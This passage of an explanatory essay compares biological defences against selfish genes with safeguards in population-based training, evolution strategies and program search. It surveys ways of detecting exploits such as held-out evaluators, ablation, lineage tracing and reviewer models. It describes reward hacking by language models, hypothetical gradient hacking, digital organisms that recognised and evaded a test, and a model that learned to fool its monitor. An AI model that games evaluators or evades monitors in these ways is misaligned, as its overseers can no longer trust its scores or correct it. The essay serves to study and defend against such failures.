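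MF-PBT's transfer rule is closer to recombination because it can separate weights from their hyperparameters, which worked better than always moving both. Recombining the weights themselves is harder because separately trained networks usually store the same skill in different places, so half of one network rarely works with half of another.

### Starting again from a single cell

Most animals grow from one fertilised egg, so the cells in each animal are genetically almost identical. A cell that stops dividing for the good of the body still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation through the eggs or sperm.

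If k random founders contribute equally to a group, r is about 1/k regardless of the group's final size. Contributors in the earlier example needed an r above 0.25, so each group would have to start from fewer than four founders.

A program could imitate this by periodically restarting each island from one agent. The closest test is Waibel and colleagues' experiment with identical robots, which did best on tasks that required cooperation. But new mutations gradually undo the effect, so the program would have to keep restarting the islands. Growing from one agent to 32 takes 31 copies, and if each copy has a 1% chance of introducing a cheat, the chance of at least one cheat is 27%.

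The biggest weakness of restarts is the choice of ancestor. An egg with a serious defect produces a body that dies, and healthier bodies replace it. But if a program restarts its only population from an agent that exploits the evaluator, every member inherits the exploit. Restarts therefore need several groups and a trustworthy way to compare them. They also remove diversity, which can trap a population, as happened to PBT on Humanoid.

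### Inheritance from one parent

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own genes and multiply inside the cell. If offspring inherited them from both parents, two lineages would compete in the same cell, and the one that copied itself faster could take over even if it supplied less energy. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother, which largely prevents this competition.

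PBT already works this way, because each clone copies its weights and hyperparameters from a single winner. Nobody appears to have studied this as a safeguard. It does not stop low learning rates from taking over, because that competition is between agents.

Inheritance by different routes can also create new conflicts. In *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, Gardner and Ubeda (2017) give the example of a male who can help half-siblings who share his mother. A gene on his X chromosome, which must have come from her, has a 50% chance of being in such a half-sibling, compared with 25% for a gene on an ordinary chromosome. If he loses 0.4 offspring by helping and the half-sibling gains 1, selection favours helping when the gene that causes it is on the X chromosome, but opposes it when the gene is on an ordinary chromosome. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes can conflict for the same reason.

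Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks can similarly conflict with the policies they train, because selection acts on the group's return for the reward networks and on individual return for the policies.

### Policing among unrelated members

Members of a group can also suppress each other's cheating. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked why parasites did not prevent early replicating molecules from forming cells, and proposed that group members may spend some of their own resources on policing. Frank (1996) stresses the theory's surprising claim that low relatedness favours the spread of policing more than high relatedness does.

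A small model shows why. Let member i's fitness be

wᵢ = [a − caᵢ + (1 − a)zᵢ/z] × [1 − (1 − a)z]

- zᵢ is how hard the member competes for a larger share, and z is the group's average.
- aᵢ is how much it polices, and a is the group's average.
- c is the cost of policing.

The first bracket is the member's share and the second is the group's output. Without policing, selection settles at z = 1 − r, so competition wastes all but a fraction r of the output. A little policing then costs a member cr and returns r(1 − r), because its relatives in the group tend to police too. Policing spreads if

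r(1 − r − c) > 0

which means that r must be above zero but below 1 − c. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.3, a group without policing keeps 30% of its output, while a fully policed group keeps 80%. With r = 0.9, a group without policing already keeps 90%, so there is too little waste to justify the cost.

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest could police each other by giving up 1 reward to take 50 from another agent. This was not enough to produce cooperation in Cleanup when the program matched agents at random and gave them no reward networks. The penalty helps only if agents learn to use it on those who fail to clean, whereas in the model, policing hits its target by assumption. Designers can instead provide the policing themselves, as Ishibashi and colleagues did with their reviewing agent.

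In biology, policing benefits a group because wasteful competition reduces the group's actual reproduction. The analogy to training fails when cheating fools the evaluator and raises the team's score, because selection then favours teams that don't police it.

### When the rest of the genome suppresses a distorter

A gene that spreads by distorting its carrier's traits may harm most other genes in the same body. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled when those other genes evolve to suppress it. They found that the larger a distorter's effect on the individual, the more likely it is to be suppressed and the faster the suppressor spreads. Selection also pushes distorters towards larger effects, which makes suppression more likely.

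A calculation illustrates the first result. Suppose a suppressor lowers every carrier's fitness by a fraction s but prevents a loss of h in carriers that also have the distorter. If a share f of the population has the distorter, and the two genes are inherited independently, the suppressor spreads when fh > s. For example, suppose 60% of animals have the distorter and the suppressor lowers fitness by 1%. If the distorter lowers fitness by 10%, the suppressor prevents an average loss of 6% and spreads. If the distorter lowers fitness by only 1%, the suppressor prevents an average loss of 0.6% and does not spread, so the distorter survives but does little damage.

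Scott and West conclude that the majority of the genome generally prevails over small "cabals" of genes, whatever the genome's size or the mutation rate. This fits evidence from fruit flies in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025), a study of a group of genes that kills sperm carrying a certain repeated sequence. In the 90 strains surveyed, suppressors were widespread, but flies had not generally escaped by losing the sequence. Suppression is not universal, however, and *Ancient gene drives* reports that some driving genes have persisted at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

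In training, the many parts that depend on the group's result could be given the power to silence a part that damages it. This seems not to have been tested directly. Natural suppressors arise by mutation in large populations over many generations, but a PBT run may have 32 agents and alter only two settings, so designers would have to build in the power to suppress. A part could then misuse that power. For example, one of EURISKO's heuristics recommended eliminating all machine-made heuristics.

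### Evolution strategies let no variant survive

The most radical rule is to copy no individual. Evolution strategies (ES) create a population of variants around one model, use the variants' scores to update that model, and then discard all the variants. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models with billions of weights.

1. The program makes N variants of the current model by adding random noise to every weight. Variant n has weights θ + σεₙ, where θ is the current weights, εₙ is the noise and σ is its size.
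2. It scores each variant on the task.
3. It converts the scores to z-scores Zₙ, which measure how many standard deviations each lies above or below the average.
4. It discards the variants and updates the model:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

The model moves towards the noise in high-scoring variants and away from the noise in low-scoring ones, with step size α. Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 on a number puzzle called Countdown.

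Suppose one of these 30 variants finds an exploit and the other 29 have equal scores. The exploiting variant's z-score is √29, or about 5.4, however large its false score is. PBT would copy that variant exactly, but this update moves the model only about 9% of the way towards it, so an exploit that needs a precise combination of weights disappears.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that evolution strategies (ES) maximises the expected reward of the perturbed models, not the reward of a single model. Suppose an exploit scores 10 for 5% of the variants around it and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, so ES would favour an honest solution that scores 1 for every variant. If the exploit worked for 20% of variants, its average would be 2 and ES would favour the exploit.

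Averaging therefore protects only against fragile exploits. CMA-ES also draws each new batch around an average, yet it produced the controllers that stopped monsters from firing in the imitation of Doom.

### A test on short answers

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. For the request "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", but any three characters would have earned the same reward.

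They compared ES with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in several of the team experiments above. Some GRPO runs had a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model, while ES had none. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs of 1,000 iterations, excluding models that hacked the reward. Divergence measures how far a model's answers moved from the original model's.

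| Method | Setting | Reward | Divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

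With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. ES reached similar rewards without doing so, and its results varied much less between runs. But the ES results come from only eight runs. If those runs were independent, seeing no hacking in any of them is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. GRPO also avoided hacking once the penalty was large enough, although finding the right penalty takes extra work.

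Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution is usually surrounded by poor ones, so averaging over variants makes the hack less attractive. They also point out that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a rewarded nonsense symbol, whereas their ES variants always chose the most probable next token. Because the experiment changed both the averaging and the randomness in choosing tokens, it cannot show that averaging prevented the hacking.

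The first explanation is plausible because *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links less reward hacking to flat maxima, where small changes in the weights barely alter the reward. That method uses gradients, so any benefit of flatness is not unique to evolution strategies.

### Later tests of evolution strategies

The version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 keeps the claim about reward hacking. No one appears to have independently replicated it, and later studies have mostly examined accuracy and side effects.

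Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared ES and GRPO on four maths and reasoning tasks with two small models. GRPO had the higher peak accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. Most gaps were about four percentage points or less, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with ES. Qiu and colleagues had found that ES did better on Countdown for every model they tested. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the two teams' results may differ because they implemented GRPO differently. If so, the result on reward hacking might also depend on the implementation.

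They also found that ES damaged abilities it wasn't training. One model nearly reached its best Countdown score after 200 iterations, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. GRPO kept HellaSwag accuracy stable. After 500 iterations, ES had changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO had.

This may be consistent with the low divergence in the test on short answers, because Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on prompts from that task, where damage to other abilities might not show. ES perturbs every weight, so weights that didn't help a variant score well still move with those that did. Biologists would call this hitchhiking, which also carries harmful genes along with the t haplotype. The damage isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, but a designer who looked only at the Countdown score would miss it.

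*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that with only two variants, z-scores erase the size of the difference between their scores. The better variant gets +1 and the worse gets −1, however much their scores differ. When the reward was simply right or wrong, turning this normalisation off let training succeed with two variants in cases where it had otherwise collapsed. Using only two variants saves computation, but turning off normalisation removes the limit on how far one enormous false score can move the model.

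### Selfish parts inside a single network

ES changes one model and copies none of its variants. Gradient descent, which trains most neural networks, doesn't create variants. Some people still compare parts of a network to selfish genes. They worry about gradient hacking, a hypothetical failure in which a model, or something inside it, influences training so that its own features survive.

In one version, a model that has its own goals and understands how it is trained could behave in a way that leads training to leave those goals alone. The other version needs no understanding and is closer to meiotic drive. Like the t haplotype, a group of connected weights might persist even though the whole would eventually do better without it. This could happen because any change to the group makes the network worse for a while.

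The main objection is that gradient descent and natural selection change their parts by different rules. If pᵢ is the share of a gene variant in a population, fᵢ is the average number of copies it leaves, and f̄ is the average over all variants, selection changes its share by

Δpᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/f̄

Gradient descent changes a weight wᵢ by

Δwᵢ = −η × ∂L/∂wᵢ

where L is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and η is the learning rate. The t haplotype can raise its own fᵢ by destroying rival sperm even while it harms the mouse. A weight has no separate count of copies to raise, and the update depends only on how changing that weight would affect the loss. If making a part stronger increases the loss, a small enough step makes it weaker. Gardner and Ubeda define a gene's "agenda" as transmitting copies of itself, and they stress that this is only a useful way of speaking. An ordinary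 weight transmits no copies, so even this way of speaking has little to describe.

This objection rules out a close parallel to drive, but parts of a network may still persist in other ways. Suppose two parts depend on each other. The loss is 1 with both in place, 3 if either changes alone, and 0 if a better arrangement replaces both. Gradient descent may stay at 1 because every small step towards the better arrangement first increases the loss. These parts can meet the removal test, but they became strong by reducing the loss rather than by taking anything from the rest of the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, discourages such dependence in roughly the way recombination does. It is widely used to reduce overfitting, but that is little evidence about whether it would stop gradient hacking.

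The objection is weaker when a network controls which of its parts get trained. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An expert that receives more text gets more training, improves, and may then receive still more, while others go almost unused. No expert is copied, but an expert's share of the training can grow because of its own local signal, even if the network would do better with more balanced training. Designers often add a penalty for uneven use, which works much like a copying quota.

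## How to detect a part that gains at the group's expense

No rule removes every opportunity to cheat, so designers also need ways to detect cheating during or after a run. Most tests depend on records that the program must keep from the start. For each variant, the log should contain its parent, group, selection score, the number of copies it left and a saved version of the variant itself. The saved versions take up most of the space. A PBT run with 32 agents and a thousand rounds produces 32,000 sets of weights, although saving only the eight winners of each round cuts this to 8,000.

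### Compare the selection score with a held-out evaluator

A held-out evaluator measures quality but plays no role in selection. Every few generations, the designers score a random sample of variants with it and plot the result beside the selection score. The warning sign is a selection score that keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, describes this as a general pattern in which selection exposes a mismatch between a proxy and an independently measured target.

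A gap between the two scores can have several causes, and rescoring with the original evaluator on fresh examples helps to separate them. Suppose a program was selected with a score of 90. On fresh examples, it scores 82 with the same evaluator and 55 with a held-out evaluator on the same scale. Luck or overfitting explains the drop of 8. The further drop of 27 comes from a difference between the two evaluators and may be an exploit.

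*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) used a held-out test of this kind on programs evolved for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Warriors evolved against a single opponent were tested on 294 warriors written by people. Each defeated only about 28% of them, but together the evolved warriors beat or matched 283. A held-out score for the whole collection would therefore have hidden how narrow each warrior was.

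The test misses any exploit that also works on the held-out evaluator. In Thaman's benchmark, a grader recomputes the answers on hidden data that the agent can't reach. The grader caught the agent that submitted an empty model file with invented results, but it missed the agent that copied its answers from the grader's own file, because those answers were correct. Only the log of files the agent read revealed that exploit. A held-out evaluator also misses a learning rate that falls too early, because the early scores are accurate.

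A held-out score may stay flat because the test is saturated, even if the variants are improving. A test is saturated when the leading systems' scores are too close together to show reliably which system is better. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

Running the test less often reduces the extra scoring it requires, but an exploit can fill a population of 32 agents in six rounds, so a check every ten rounds may come after the takeover. If the designers have saved the variants, they can at least test the skipped rounds later.

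### Run an equal population that never copies

The second test compares the population with another run that has the same number of variants, starting settings and amount of computation, but no copying. In program search, the nearest equivalent is to ask the language model to edit the original program every time. If the population that copies ends with a lower held-out result, selection did harm. The MF-PBT experiments used random search for this comparison, and PBT fell behind it on four of five tasks after a billion steps. A comparison at 50 million steps would have missed most of that, so both populations need to train for the full length.

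This test cannot identify the part responsible, and it measures only the net effect of copying. If copying spreads good strategies that add 10 points and an exploit that subtracts 4, the copying population finishes 6 points ahead and the test does not reveal the exploit.

The test at least doubles the computation, and a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If final results vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, it takes about 16 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of s. Few teams have enough compute to do that for a large model. They could instead save the population partway through a run and continue it twice, once with copying and once without. Both branches then start from the same agents, which removes some of the variation, but the comparison can't measure harm that copying did before the split.

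### Remove a part or move it to other groups

The most direct test for a team is to remove one member and measure the result again. This is the same calculation as for a difference reward, used here for diagnosis. If the team does better without the member, the member was harming it. If nothing changes, the member may be a free rider, or a teammate may be making up for its absence. Removing both of them tells these cases apart, because the result falls if either one was doing necessary work.

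Some teams can't run with a member missing, so the designers have to put another agent in its place. Suppose that four ordinary agents score 10 each, for a total of 40. When agent X replaces one of them, it scores 14, but each of its three teammates drops to 7, and the total falls to 35. X ranks first in every team it joins but lowers the team's total by 5 points. Testing the same three teammates with X and then with an ordinary agent, from the same starting conditions, makes this difference easier to distinguish from noise.

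A held-out evaluator should measure the group's result. If a part raises the group's selection score through an exploit, removing that part lowers the score and makes the part look valuable.

Removing a member from a finished team also measures only its current effect. X might have displaced better agents hundreds of rounds ago and be harmless among those that remain. To find out, the designers would have to retrain from an earlier saved population with X excluded, which takes as much computation as the part of the run they repeat. Removing each member in turn from eight finished teams of four takes far less, at 32 extra evaluations.

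### Apply the Price equation to the log

The Price equation splits a trait's spread into selection within groups and selection between them. Calculating the split takes almost no computation if the program has logged the copies it made. A trait is suspicious if it gains copies within groups while the groups that carry more of it do worse.

Suppose three islands hold ten programs each, and some programs skip a check on their own output. Each copy in the log counts toward its parent's island, even if the copy migrated.

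| | Island A | Island B | Island C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that skip the check | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Copies they left | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Copies the other programs left | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Copies per program | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Share that skips the check, among copies | 30.8% | 70.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% |
| Average held-out score | 60 | 54 | 48 | 54 |

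- Between groups: the islands' copies per program differ from the mean by +0.3, 0 and −0.3, and their starting shares by −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The average product is −0.06.
- Within groups: the shares rise by 0.108, 0.2 and 0.057. Multiplied by copies per program, these are 0.14, 0.20 and 0.04, which average 0.127.

The sum is 0.067, which matches the rise from 50% to 56.7%. The overall share shows only that the trait is becoming slightly more common. The split shows that it spreads quickly inside every island, while the islands where it is most common fall behind the others.

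If skipping the check fooled the evaluator, islands with more of these programs might send out more copies, and both terms would be positive. Comparing the starting shares with the held-out scores guards against this. Their covariance is −1.2, and dividing it by the variance of the shares, 0.06, gives a slope of −20. If the relationship is linear, an island where every program skips the check would score about 20 points lower than one where none does.

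Three islands are far too few to rely on, because the shares and the held-out scores would fall in exactly opposite order one time in six by chance alone. The designers also have to know which trait to label. They could screen many candidates automatically, but testing 200 harmless traits at the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten false positives. With hyperparameters, the log should record the value before the program changes it, or a drift such as the 2% per copy in the original PBT will look like selection. A trait can also be common in failing groups without causing the failure, so the equation is most useful for finding traits to test by removal.

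### Trace a gain back to the change that introduced it

When a variant looks suspicious, the designers can trace its ancestors through the log and rescore them with both the selection evaluator and a held-out one. The goal is to find the first ancestor whose selection score jumped while its held-out score did not. If the gap persists once it appears, a binary search needs to rescore only about ten ancestors in a lineage of a thousand. The designers can then undo the change introduced in that ancestor and rescore the program to test whether the change caused the gain. They can also use the log to find every other descendant that may have inherited the change.

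Artificial-life researchers have had suitable records for decades. Discover (2005) describes Avida, a system of self-copying programs that automatically records every mutation in every organism. Program search can do the same by storing each edit. PBT is harder to trace because a million training steps may change every weight between one round and the next. A trace can still find the round in which an exploit appeared, but it can't isolate a single edit for someone to inspect.

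Tracing lineages does not help when an exploit spreads without inheritance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes such a case from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Programs were scored on how closely their output matched target files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave it and all its peers a perfect score.

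Tracing back from any of those peers would not have turned up an edit that caused the problem, which suggests that something shared has changed. An easy safeguard is to keep one reference program whose correct score is known and rescore it regularly. If its score changes, the problem is in the evaluator or its files.

Tracing also works poorly when an exploit develops through many small changes. For example, the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers may have had no single ancestor in which the exploit began.

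### Replay present variants against stored ancestors

In competitive populations, a variant's score depends on its opponents. A win rate of 50% could mean that both sides are improving equally, that neither is improving, or that they are cycling through strategies, as in rock–paper–scissors. When a population often plays paper, scissors does well, and once scissors is common, rock does well. Each new strategy gains copies by exploiting the current opponents, but the population ends up no better than before.

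Cliff and Miller proposed a test in 1995 for runs with two populations. After the run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. The results form a grid, shaded by who won. Under steady progress, individuals beat older opponents by larger margins, and the shading changes smoothly. Under regular cycling, they beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones, which produces diagonal bands.

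Real grids are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published grids. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular, tartan-like pattern of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Using rock–paper–scissors, they showed that irregular cycling and random drift both produce tartan, so the two can't be distinguished from the grid alone. They recommend adding a measure specific to the problem, such as a record of which move the best player favours in each generation.

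In their simplest experiment, two populations of 20 played for 256 generations and completed a cycle about every 40 generations. The full grid for one population needs 32,896 pairings, about a third of the 102,400 in the run. Using only every tenth generation reduces this to a few hundred. But samples taken every 40 generations would fall at the same point in the cycle each time, so the population would seem not to change.

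Beating ancestors is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, ancient and new competitors, and report that cycling is the most common outcome of such experiments. To avoid cycling, Kumar and colleagues evolved each new Core War program against all previous champions, and the programs became more general over many rounds. But because the programs were selected for beating their ancestors, those wins were no longer independent evidence. Results against the human-written warriors were still independent, because those warriors took no part in selection.

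### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

The self-copying programs mentioned earlier as a case of an inherited exploit evolved to hide their speed from a test that decided which of them survived. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes the experiment, in which Charles Ofria studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism could do well by performing tasks, which made it run and so copy itself faster, or by being robust to harmful mutations. Robustness matters because selection favours the cloud of related mutants with the highest average copying rate, which may not contain the fastest single copier. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* confirmed this in related experiments.

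To study robustness alone, Ofria eliminated mutants that copied faster than their parents in an isolated test. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then rose after the organisms evolved to stop copying during the test. They could recognise the test because it always supplied the same inputs.

Ofria then gave the test environment inputs from the same random distribution as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could then copy faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during normal life and eliminating any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

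Repeating the isolated test would have been a weaker fix. Organisms passed the test by not performing the task, so one that performed it half the time would pass five independent tests only 3% of the time, but one that performed it a tenth of the time would pass 59% of the time. More tests would therefore have favoured organisms that cheated less often. The final fix measured copying in the organisms' normal environment, so they had no separate test to recognise and could not rely on a single lucky result.

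### When the detector takes part in selection

As with Vesper's filter, any detector that removes suspected cheats becomes part of the local signal, and selection favours the exploits it misses.

Suppose a search has 1,000 programs, 50 of which contain exploits, and an exploit doubles the number of copies a program leaves. A detector inspects every program in every round, catches 90% of the exploits and has no false positives. Whether the exploits die out or spread depends on why the detector misses the other 10%.

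If the misses are random, each copy of an exploit has a separate 10% chance of passing. A program with an exploit then leaves 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 surviving copies for every one that an honest program leaves, and exploits die out. But if the detector always misses the same kind of exploit, the five programs that use it and all their descendants pass every time. They make up 14% of the population after five rounds and 84% after ten. The detector flagged 45 programs at the start and flags none afterwards, unless new exploits of the kinds it recognises appear. Cheating seems to have stopped because nothing is flagged, but the detector's miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%.

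More generally, an exploit spreads if

a × m > 1 − f

where a is its copying advantage over honest programs, m is the chance that a copy of it passes the detector, and f is the share of honest programs that the detector wrongly removes. Selection favours exploits with a larger m, so the value that designers measure before a run tends to be too low.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar difference between random and systematic errors. They trained a small language model on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests, and penalised answers that a monitor flagged. When the monitor was an ordinary language-model judge or a probe that reads the model's internal activity, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70%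 or 90% of the time did as well or better at preventing it, even though the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

The model had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It added explanations after the code in 5% of reward hacks without a monitor and in 29% with the judge, and the judge was slightly worse at recognising hacks that had them. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. These experiments trained one model at a time by gradient updates, without copying, but copying should also favour hacks that exploit the judge's systematic errors.

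### Keep some tests out of selection

One remedy is to reserve some tests for audits and never use them to decide which variants get copied. A variant can still pass such a test by accident, but passing doesn't make it more likely to be copied. A reviewer like the one in Vesper could still filter parents, as long as a second reviewer with different weaknesses checks a sample of the variants that pass.

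An audit is useful only if someone acts on it, but acting on it can reintroduce selection. Suppose that 80% of runs end in an exploit and the held-out test misses a tenth of those. If the designers repeat the run until one passes, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2), or 29%, of the runs they accept will still contain an exploit. That is much lower than 80%, but higher than the 10% miss rate might suggest. This selection is much weaker than selection over a thousand rounds of copying, because each run is tested only once and inherits nothing from earlier runs.

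When a test raises an alarm, finding and repairing the flaw in the evaluator is safer than rerunning the search until the alarm stops. Once a test has influenced many such decisions, the designers should probably treat it as part of selection and replace it.

### How accurate automated reviewers are

A search with thousands of variants produces too many logs to read by hand, so language models increasingly review them. Their accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, GPT-5 made one false accusation on the unambiguous problems and had no known misses, but many model judges were wrong on a problem with a faulty test case. According to *EvilGenie*, contest problems are probably much easier to review than large codebases with complex goals.

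Results were much worse on more varied records. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested reviewers on 517 synthetic records of programming sessions, of which 249 were clean. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score is an average of F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Models were worse at recognising hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than those visible in the form of the code.

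Comparison also worked better when more of the records were clean, so it suits the early stage of a takeover, when a reviewer can compare one strange program with many ordinary ones. After the takeover, most programs contain the exploit, so it no longer stands out.

Thaman applied fixed rules to the logs to flag exploits, instead of using a language model. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs. However, finding none in 50 is still compatible with exploits in almost 6% of unflagged runs. If the rules flag about 6.5% of all runs, they could be missing nearly half of the exploits. Thaman also notes that the rules may miss new kinds of exploit.

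False alarms matter most when exploits are rare. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two language-model judges found reward hacking in 21% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. If 76% of runs contain an exploit, 98% of the reviewer's flags are correct. If only 1% do, as might happen when an exploit first appears in a population, 15% of the flags are correct. A person would then have to check an average of six or seven flagged programs to find one real exploit, which is manageable in a search of a few hundred programs.

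### Which tests reveal which exploits

| Kind of exploit | Tests most likely to reveal it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A setting that raises early scores and limits later training | Equal population without copying, trained for the full length; barring the setting from the whole population | Held-out evaluator; removing a single agent |
| A false score inherited by copying | Held-out evaluator by generation; lineage trace | Price equation using copies alone |
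| A false score spread through shared files or records | Reference program; held-out evaluator | Lineage trace |
| A correct answer copied from the grader | Review of logs | Held-out check of the answer alone |
| A member that takes from its teammates | Moving it to other groups; Price equation | Its own score |
| Free riding | Removing the member, then its possible substitutes | The team's score |
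| A part that credits itself for others' work | Removing the part; checking that payments balance | The part's recorded credit |
| A strategy that beats only current opponents | Replay against ancestors; held-out opponents | Current win rate |
| Behaviour that changes during a test | Measurement during normal running, followed along the lineage | Any test that the variant can recognise |
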